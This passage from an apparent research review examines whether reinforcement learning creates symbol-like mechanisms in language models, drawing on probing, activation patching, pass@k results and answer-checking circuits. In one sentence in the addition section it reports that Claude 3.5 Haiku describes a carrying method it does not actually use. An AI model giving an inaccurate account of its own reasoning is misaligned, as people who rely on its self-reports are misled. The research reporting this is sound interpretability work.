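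The first three scores were already perfect before training, so they could not improve. The other three could have improved but stayed the same, although the model played far better after training. A more flexible probe raised the score for strategic situation only to 0.75 before training and 0.73 after. Even the lower scores are well above what the probes achieved on scrambled labels, so the model had some information about strategy, but these probes did not find that training added any.

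Reinforcement learning did change how prominent each property was. Nagar and Tan used t-SNE to draw two-dimensional maps of the activations and measured how cleanly each property separated the positions along the map's main axis. At layer 12 of 28, this measure fell from 5,285 to 316 for turn and rose from 274 to 2,330 for game stage. For strategic situation it rose only from 82 to 194. They conclude that reinforcement learning reorganised information the model already had, and that the model plays better because it relies more on what the prompt already contains.

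These numbers are weaker evidence for the rise of game stage than they appear, because t-SNE distorts distances. The researchers also looked at the main axis of variation in the raw activations. The share of this variation explained by turn fell from 15.1% to 6.2%, consistent with the t-SNE map, but the share explained by game stage stayed near 20% rather than rising.

### Equivalent boards and redrawn boards

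The behavioural tests are easier to interpret. If a model treats equivalent positions as equivalent, its move on a rotated board should be the rotated version of its move on the original, even when the move is bad. The largest model chose matching moves on 56.7% of board pairs from groups it had trained on and 57.7% of those from groups it had never seen. On pairs where each board has only one best move, the rates were 60.0% and 62.7%.

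So the model does not apply a strict symmetry rule, but a model that used symmetry and sometimes made mistakes would also score below 100%. With the random division, the model found the best move on about 62% of the positions with a single best move. If its errors on the two boards of a pair were independent, it would find the best move on both about 39% of the time, and matching mistakes would raise the match rate by a few points. The moves actually matched in 60.5% of pairs. The model's choices on equivalent boards are therefore related, though perhaps only because some positions are hard in every orientation.

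Nagar and Tan also changed the board's symbols and layout in the prompt. Replacing X and O with random characters lowered the largest model's accuracy from 75.6% to 70.1%. Drawing the board with text characters, instead of describing it row by row in words, lowered it to 50.3%. Random legal moves would be optimal 39.2% of the time on boards with at least five moves left and 76.0% of the time on boards with at most two, so 50.3% may reflect very little skill. This is strong evidence that the model's play depends on how the prompt presents the board as well as on the position.

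One result fits the cue view less well. After correcting for chance, the model did worse on nearly full boards, where we might expect a model that relies on cues to do best because the answer is easiest to read from the prompt. It achieved 29.7% of the possible improvement over random legal play on boards with at most two moves left, compared with 40.2% on boards with at least five. Its raw accuracy, however, was higher on the nearly full boards.

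### Where the model settles on a move

To find out which activations affect the move, Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair differ only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces, which gives them different best moves. Nagar and Tan then patched the activations at the answer position from one board into the model's run on the other.

| Intervention | Times the model chose the other board's best move, out of 100 |
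|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Activations from the paired board, at layer 25 | 66 |
| Activations from an unrelated board | 12 |

The result with the unrelated board shows that not every disturbance has the same effect. Making the same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour. Steering along the direction that represents whose turn it is also never made the model answer with the other player's moves, at any layer or strength.

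These results locate the decision late in the network, but they weaken the argument from prominence. Training had rearranged the middle layers, but the researchers could not change the move by intervening there, so there is no direct evidence that the model chooses its moves by turn or game stage. The failure at earlier layers is not conclusive, because the relevant information may still have been at other positions in the text, such as the board description, and later layers could have copied it from there.

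The map of the model's representations covers 11 layers and stops at layer 24, one layer before the one where patching worked. It also covers only concepts that the researchers listed or that their clustering found, so the model could have learned a useful abstraction that nobody tested for.

An even larger gap is that the probes read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. A reasoning model can work out a threat in its chain of thought and use the result a few lines later, which would not show up at the end of the prompt. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this. They also give examples of plans the model wrote, but these are not impressive. In one, O is to move on a board with the rows "O O X", "X X empty" and "empty O X". The model wrote that O should take the empty square in the middle row "to force a win". The researchers note that this move is optimal, but X can complete a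 line on either empty square, so O has already lost and both moves are equally good.

The models were also very small, and Nagar and Tan do not claim that their findings hold for frontier models. The two smaller ones played much worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, finding the best move 42.1% and 27.3% of the time after training. If understanding strategy takes more capacity than these models have, their failure to learn it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

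### Adding without the schoolbook method

A model that does not apply a rule must get so many answers right in some other way. Researchers have worked out this alternative in most detail for addition and subtraction, though in models without reasoning training.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four general-purpose models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and used activation patching to find which components affect the answers. Neurons are the units in a model that each compute a single number, and about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic.

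Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One responds to subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but their contributions add up, and for 226 − 68 the total is highest for 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

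In a test of this idea, switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type's pattern by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the unmodified model made a mistake, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but their combined effect in favor of the right answer was too weak. Checkpoints from one model's pretraining showed the heuristics developing gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

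The models in this study treat numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens, which makes it hard for them to work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read digits separately might use a different method.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimates that the result is about 92. The other looks up the last digit in a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

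When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in its computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

Although it is called a heuristic, the two-path method always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5, because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. This is fairly easy with two-digit numbers, but with ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. The schoolbook method handles one column at a time, so it doesn't need more precision for longer numbers. Long numbers are therefore a better test of whether a model follows the rule.

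There is also some evidence of more general structure. Lindsey and colleagues found that the component for "6 plus 9" is active in many texts that do not look like arithmetic. In one, the model had to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number, 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model was evidently using one addition step in very different contexts. (The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.)

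*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when language models add several numbers, the activations for a given output digit form separate groups according to the carry from the previous column. A model could therefore have the information that the schoolbook method needs, even if it doesn't use it as that method does.

Neither the neuron study nor the Claude study shows how reinforcement learning affects arithmetic. A reasoning model can also write the addition out column by column. It might then get each single-digit sum from a memorised table, much as people do, and follow the carrying rule in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies these written carries, found no earlier work establishing that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

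### Reasoning outside the training data

If written reasoning consists of familiar patterns, it should break down on combinations that the model has not seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The researchers trained small models from scratch to apply two operations in a row and write out the result.

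The models solved every problem that used combinations of operations from the training data, but only 0.01% of those that used a new combination of familiar operations. After practising three of the four possible combinations, a model that had to move the first letter to the end twice wrote correct steps but almost always gave the wrong answer.

The opposite happened when the researchers reversed the order of the operations. A model trained to change the letters and then move one was told to move one first. It got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. Either order turns APPLE into CCYRN, so the model could write the steps in the order it had practised and still reach the right answer. It was clearly following a familiar pattern instead of the instruction.

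Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The formula puts a limit on how badly a model can do, but it doesn't imply that performance must get worse as Δ grows. When the test combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so in this case the theorem excludes nothing.

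The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, but they have two weaknesses as support for this view. First, training on only three combinations of two operations does little to make a model learn how operations combine in general. Adding a tiny share of the new combination to the training data, about 0.015%, was enough for the models to adapt quickly, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed. Second, the models learned by imitating worked examples, not through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better than imitation in the grammar experiment, where it produced valid macros, and in the work of Yuan and colleagues.

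### Consistency across versions of a question

Researchers can check whether small changes to a question affect a model's answer without access to the model's internals, which they usually lack for the strongest models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote 136 groups of four questions that are easy for people. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

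The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

Most of this gap has little to do with rules, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects. On the groups that test mathematics and step-by-step procedures, the best model scored 98.3% even on the strict measure. The researchers also selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions.

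Some errors do look like reliance on cues. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version in the prompt, or accepted a false premise. In one group of spatial questions with four slightly different versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11. Either it contains a misleading cue, or something in it is harder to make out.

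Extra reasoning helped mainly on tasks where rules matter. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. *FormInv* (2026) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Among nine models tested on reworded versions of hard theorems, the two reasoning models were the most consistent, although reasoning made no systematic difference on easier theorems. It is hard to see why more reasoning would make answers so much more consistent if a model's written reasoning were only a display of familiar phrases.

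Inconsistency also does not prove that a model lacks the rule, because a person who knows how to add can still make mistakes in a long sum. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from the smallest models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure in text. In 42 of them, the model derived the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

*AI-rithmetic* (2026) documents similar slips in long additions by leading 2025 models. In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong at a borderline sum, where the digits added up to 9 or 10. The carry errors largely fit a simple formula, in which a model has the same chance p of failing at each borderline carry and so gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2% and 30 borderline carries, it would succeed about 55% of the time. We would expect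 this from a model that has learned the carrying rule but applies it imperfectly. But a model that only estimates carries would also make most of its mistakes at borderline carries, since a rough estimate is most likely to confuse 9 with 10.

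## The view that symbol-like mechanisms come from pretraining

On the third view, networks acquire symbol-like mechanisms while learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning makes them use these mechanisms more reliably or for longer. For example, a model that usually carries digits correctly but sometimes slips may have learned the rule long before it was rewarded for right answers. Proponents of this view agree with Nagar and Tan that reinforcement learning mostly redirects what a model already has, but they think the model has much more to begin with.

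### From words to roles and back

Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account of such machinery. They studied Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and no reasoning training, which completed their ABA and ABB patterns correctly 95% of the time. Take this prompt, with two complete examples and the start of a third, where the right answer is "key":

dog cat dog / sun pen sun / key map

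Yang and colleagues propose that the model finds the answer in three stages, with different attention heads at work in each.

1. **Symbol abstraction heads** act in early layers, at the last word of each complete example. At the second "sun", they attend back to the first "sun" because the two match. They then copy mainly the matching word's position in its example, not the word itself. The activations at the second "sun" now contain something like "same as the first item", and so do those at the second "dog". This shared label works as the variable A.
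2. **Symbolic induction heads** act in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the two complete examples and pick up their labels. Both are A, so the heads predict that an A comes next, without yet settling on a word.
3. **Retrieval heads** act in later layers. They find the item that plays role A in the unfinished example, which is "key", and copy it to the output.

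If the examples had been "dog cat cat" and "sun pen pen", the label would have been B, and the same procedure would have returned "map".

To test this, the researchers patched activations between prompts and measured the change in the model's preference between the two candidate answers. For example, if the score for "key" is 4 points above the score for "map" before patching and 2 points below it afterwards, the patch has an effect of 6. When the paired prompts differed in the role of each example's last word, patching had its effect in early layers at the last word of each example and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. When the paired prompts had the same pattern but the two words of the unfinished example were swapped, patching had its effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. These locations fit the three stages.

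The researchers also removed heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause the same drop.

The model evidently uses these roles, but the variables are only approximately abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

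The removal test may also fail to isolate symbol handling, because removing the symbolic induction heads could damage the model's general ability to learn from examples. These heads are largely the same ones that earlier researchers found to produce "function vectors", which represent whatever task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The two scores have a correlation of 0.82.

The three stages apply a rule but do not include a check. The model works out which role comes next and fills it, but it never compares a proposed word with the rule and rejects it.

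### What makes a network learn roles

Yang and colleagues studied a model that was already trained, so they could not say why the mechanism had formed. Li and Webb looked for the cause by varying their networks' training data in four ways, including manipulating the tokens' roles.

Their measure in every case was the flip rate, the share of prompts on which swapping the role switches the answer. To swap a role, they averaged the activations at the last token of the example over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call these averages e_A and e_B. While the network processed a new ABA prompt, they changed the activations z at that position, in every layer at once, to

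z − e_A + e_B

The particular tokens mostly cancel out in the averages, so this should replace role A with role B and leave the rest alone.

| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

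The low flip rate with 200 examples is unsurprising, because those networks also failed on new prompts. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 solved new prompts, but swapping the role hardly ever changed their answers, so they had evidently learned a statistical method that did not depend on the role.

Using ten rules instead of two made that method much less attractive, but the patterns also grew from the usual three tokens to five, as in ABCBA. The longer patterns may therefore account for some of the jump from 5% to 95%.

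Networks with small vocabularies could still develop a symbol-like mechanism with enough training. One with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50 had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A network with two layers took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical method. If so, a network can move from a shortcut to something like a rule with no change in its training data or test scores.

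The mechanism did not seem to depend on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers removed three features that looked useful for handling symbols, one at a time, and flip rates stayed between about 90% and 100%. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, but that result is harder to interpret. The perceptron has no separate activations for each token, so the researchers had to add the difference to its whole internal state, and they do not know how it represents the roles.

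These experiments explain only part of what Yang and colleagues found. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate directions, then rotated those directions according to the rule so that the right word lined up with the output.

The pretraining text of a large model is far more diverse than any of these datasets, so pretraining likely produces roles of this kind. But the result concerns data diversity rather than the stage of training, so reinforcement learning on sufficiently varied problems might have the same effect. Li and Webb did not test that.

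### The same puzzle under other names

Completing an ABA pattern takes a single step, while reasoning models work through thousands of words. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) looked for abstract roles in QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, as it solved Blocksworld puzzles.

In Blocksworld, the model must rearrange four blocks using the actions "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack". It can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block with another on top. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules, which the prompt states, but replaces the names of the actions and of conditions such as "on the table" with unrelated words.

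| Names for pick up, put down, stack and unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| The normal names | 96% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

A program that applied the rules would score the same whatever names the puzzle used, but QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to about 47% across the main set of namings. It did worst when the new names formed a coherent story of their own, such as gardening, probably because their usual meanings interfered. Interference cannot be the whole explanation, since the model solved only 29% of the puzzles with invented words, which have no usual meaning. The range leaves out one naming made of random strings, where the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, translated the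 strings back and scored 65%.

Even so, QwQ-32B did much better than its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 21% of the normal puzzles and none of those with the names "attack" and "feast". On the puzzles with these names, QwQ-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens each, compared with about 1,400 for the base model.

To see what changed during the reasoning, the researchers averaged the activations wherever each action's name appeared and subtracted the average over all the actions, repeating this at several points in the text. The representations of "attack" and "illuminate", which both stand for "pick up", became more alike as the model reasoned, until their similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The representations of different actions moved apart. Both changes also occurred with the normal names, so the model was not merely compensating for strange words.

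When Kharlapenko and colleagues had the base model read the text that QwQ-32B had written, its representations converged in a similar way, but slightly more slowly. They conclude that this adaptation is common to large language models and that reasoning models differ because they write enough text to make use of it. This is some of the most direct evidence for the third view. But the base model could not have produced this reasoning itself, so the comparison shows only that it can adapt to a good explanation of the puzzle when given one.

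The researchers then tested whether the adapted representations improve accuracy. They took representations from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the activations early in new attempts, at a strength of one third. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points at layer 20 and 1.4 at layer 40 with vectors averaged over all the namings, and by 1.6 points at layer 20 with vectors from the same naming. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered it by 0.4 points.

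These effects are small, equivalent to one or two extra puzzles in a hundred, and only just significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Kharlapenko and colleagues made eight such comparisons, so we would expect 0.4 of them to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. They mention gains of around 10 points for some namings, but those come from choosing the best of four layers for each naming.

The comparisons with shuffled vectors gave mixed results. Replacing the activations at the action names with the average vector for the right action gave better results than using the average for a wrong one. Subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. But adding shuffled vectors in later layers improved accuracy about as much as adding the correct ones. The model also remained reasonably accurate when a single vector replaced all four actions.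 It probably relies heavily on information elsewhere in the text and only modestly on the adapted names.

### Reasoning habits in the base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning without changing a base model's parameters. If the base model already has the necessary abilities, steering it at the right moments should produce the same effect.

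They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories of behaviour, such as checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal or going back to try something else. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards that behaviour. The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to apply.

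Steering closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, compared with 11% for four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. For the largest of the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. Steering with a randomly chosen category closed 20% to 28% of the gap, and steering in random directions made the base model worse.

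Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. Their result fits this conclusion well, but the reasoning model determines what the steered base model does at each disagreement, and those decisions may account for much of the skill. On harder problems, steering closed only 49% to 60% of the gap for the two larger models, so reinforcement learning may also have taught them something new.

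The categories are also much broader than symbolic operations. A direction that makes a model start checking its work does not tell us whether the check applies a rule. (Lee and colleagues did find components for recognising a correct solution in their base model as well as in the trained one.)

QwQ-32B fits the third view less well. Steering closed only about 20% of the gap. The model also learned from written demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so the difference between it and its base model in the block puzzles cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

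### The dispute over pass@k

The argument about whether reinforcement learning adds anything new has mostly relied on pass@k, which requires no access to a model's internals. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started it by giving base models as many attempts as they needed to catch up. These are their results for a model of seven billion parameters:

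| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the single-try score on the harder test, Omni-MATH, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, and the base model had solved all 19 of those. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of them.

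Lucky guesses explain little of this result. The researchers read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the models rarely got right. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, and the trained model did for 23.

They also measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

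exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(token))

where P is the probability that the base model gives each token in turn. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity, similar to the solutions the base model was most likely to write itself. Yue and colleagues infer that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than the others because it comes from two problems, and because perplexity averages over many tokens, so it can stay low even when the base model is very unlikely to produce one decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

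Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite position later in 2025 with ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning. It adds measures to keep the model exploring and periodically resets the reference copy of the model. They argued that base models match models trained with reinforcement learning only in areas such as mathematics, where the base models' earlier training was already strong, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's abilities elsewhere.

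Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, some of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The picture varied from task to task:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the single-try score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
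- On a task that involves counting legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on a single try, and the starting model led by 40% to 30% after 1,024 attempts.
- On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring task, the first version of the ProRL model kept its lead at the highest number of attempts tested.

Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports what Liu and colleagues argued. Some of the 48 may be due to luck. If both models have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each gets 8,192 attempts, exactly one model will solve it about 47% of the time. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why there were more than three times as many losses.

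ProRL's starting model is also not a base model like those in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. An ability in the starting model could therefore come from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from pretraining.

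Matsutani and colleagues also counted how many distinct solutions a model writes in 256 attempts, treating similarly worded ones as the same. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning cut a small base model's distinct wrong solutions from 88 to 46 per problem, and its correct ones from 4.4 to 3.3. Training the model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 raised the correct ones to 22 but left 82 wrong ones. These figures suggest that a model trained with reinforcement learning does better on one attempt and worse on hundreds because it tries fewer approaches.

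### Later replies

Some researchers have replied by disputing how to count a success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. The paper argues that reinforcement learning does promote better reasoning by this measure.

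But such results depend on the prompt given to the starting model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) uses a similar measure, with 192 attempts, to test a model on 50 hard problems. The model can answer with or without a thinking mode. Another language model judged the reasoning.

| | Without thinking mode | With thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 50% |
| After reinforcement learning | 52% | 60% |

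In thinking mode, the starting model could already solve about as many problems as the trained model, so most of the apparent gain from training in the left column was available through a change of prompt, as the third view would predict. The remaining difference of 10 points in thinking mode amounts to five problems.

Other replies concern the decline in pass@k. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems still fell because the model stopped solving others. The total can therefore fall despite real gains on particular problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves occasionally, since there are no successes to lose on problems it never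 solves.

The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a compromise in which reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This would also fit the string-rewriting experiment, where training enabled the model to solve problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16,384 attempts.

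### Why pass@k cannot identify a mechanism

Even if everyone agreed on the counts, they would not show how a model solves a problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can find new solutions without gaining a new skill. When a problem takes many steps that must all be right, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It succeeds on about 1 attempt in 27,000, so its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is below 1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model succeeds on 12% of attempts and is almost certain to solve the problem within 256. A problem that seemed impossible has become easy, although the model uses the same steps as before.

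The opposite can happen too. A model might learn a general method for one type of problem but also become more repetitive, so that it no longer finds solutions to other types by chance. Its pass@256 would then fall even though it had acquired a new mechanism.

The 48 questions that ProRL gained and the 175 it lost do not show whether reinforcement learning created a symbolic mechanism. No other result in this section shows reinforcement learning creating one either. Yang and colleagues and Li and Webb studied networks trained without it, and the adaptation in QwQ-32B also occurs in its base model. Reinforcement learning may still be able to create such a mechanism. The most direct test would be to look for symbol abstraction heads in the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which none of these researchers did.

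## How reasoning models check their own answers

Lee and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, but they were looking for the parts that check answers, not for symbol abstraction heads. Their Countdown model is well suited to this search because training made its output so uniform that the researchers always know where to find its verdict ("this works", or "not" and the target).

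### From the verdict back to the target

Lee and colleagues began near the end of the network. The last step of a language model turns activations into scores for possible next words, and researchers can apply that step to earlier layers to see which words score highly there. The team did this for 300 attempts, at the point where the model gave its verdict. In the last few layers, words such as "SUCCESS" and "bingo" scored highly after correct attempts, while Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible" often did after failed ones.

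Next they trained a probe at each of the model's 36 layers, on about 328,000 examples, to predict whether the model would write "this" or "not". Probes past the first few layers were usually more than 90% accurate. The probes predict the model's verdict, which can be wrong.

The researchers then used the probes to find the parts that produce the verdict. Each layer contains a block whose output is a weighted sum of vectors:

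m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v stay the same after training, while the weights m depend on the text. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's direction for "this" and the 50 most similar to its direction for "not". Many of these vectors, mostly in the second half of the network, raise the scores of recognisable words. One raises the scores of "correctly" and "accurately", and another raises those of "failed" and "not enough". We can call the first group success vectors and the second group failure vectors.

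Because the prompt contains the target, Lee and colleagues guessed that attention heads compare the result of each attempt with it and activate the success vectors when the two match. They looked for heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt is correct, and found 33 among the model's 576. All but one of these are in the first 22 layers, while the success vectors that matter are mostly in layer 18 and above, so most of the heads act early enough to activate them.

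To narrow down the set of attention heads, they scored each head by how strongly its weights would activate the success vectors. They then switched heads off one at a time until the model stopped recognising its own solutions, which took three heads, all in layer 17.

### Switching the parts off

The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and correctly marked as solved. The researchers switched off the chosen parts of the model whenever it was about to give a verdict and counted how often it then failed to confirm a correct solution within 100 tokens.

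| Parts switched off | Share of all such parts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Success vectors in layers 18 to 36 | 0.45% | "this" became less likely but remained the top choice on average |
| 33 heads that attend to the target | 5.7% | The model almost always failed to confirm its solution |
| Three of those heads | 0.5% | The same |

Without the heads, the model labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept searching indefinitely. For comparison, the researchers also switched off random sets of 33 heads and random sets of three, averaging the results over five draws for each size.

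Zeroing the success vectors had a much smaller effect. The average probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives different figures in different places), but "this" was still the most likely word. So these vectors contribute to the verdict but don't fully determine it.

Oddly, the model failed more often when the researchers zeroed the failure vectors as well. This happened because the function that sets the weights m gives inactive vectors a slightly negative weight instead of zero. A failure vector with a negative weight pushes towards success, so the inactive failure vectors had made the model more likely to output "this works".

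Switching off the three heads also reduced the weights of most of the top success vectors to around zero or below. This is evidence that the target affects the verdict through the heads and then the success vectors. But the heads must also affect the verdict in some other way, because removing the success vectors alone did not reverse it.

Lee and colleagues say they found a necessary component of a possibly larger circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads gave them different sets that also disabled checking, most of them with 8 to 17 heads. One head in layer 17 appears in every set they list, so it may be especially important, but they do not report testing it alone.

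### The base model and a larger model

The researchers tested the base model with five worked examples in the prompt so that it would write in the same format. Switching off the wider set of heads disrupted the base model's checking almost every time, counting cases where it first rejected a correct solution and then accepted it. Switching off the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had and concentrated it in fewer heads.

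This fits the view that symbol-like mechanisms come from pretraining, but the evidence that training concentrated the mechanism in three heads is weaker than the evidence that the base model already had it. The researchers chose those heads using the trained model's weights, so we would expect them to matter most in that model. The base model was also given five examples, which the trained model was not.

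They repeated the work on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. This model learned by imitating text that DeepSeek-R1 had written, not directly through reinforcement learning, so we can learn little from it about how reinforcement learning affects checking. In this model, 552 of the 1,920 heads gave at least 5% of their attention to the target. When these heads were switched off, the model usually called a correct solution wrong and then corrected itself, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

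Disabling a smaller set of 351 heads disrupted the model more than disabling the 552 did, but 351 is still 18% of its heads and far more than the three in the Countdown model. When the researchers selected heads using the original 10% threshold, the model failed completely in only 0.4% of cases and temporarily in another 25%. The larger model evidently has other ways to notice a match, and because it writes more freely, it can check the same attempt twice.

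### Reading correctness from activations

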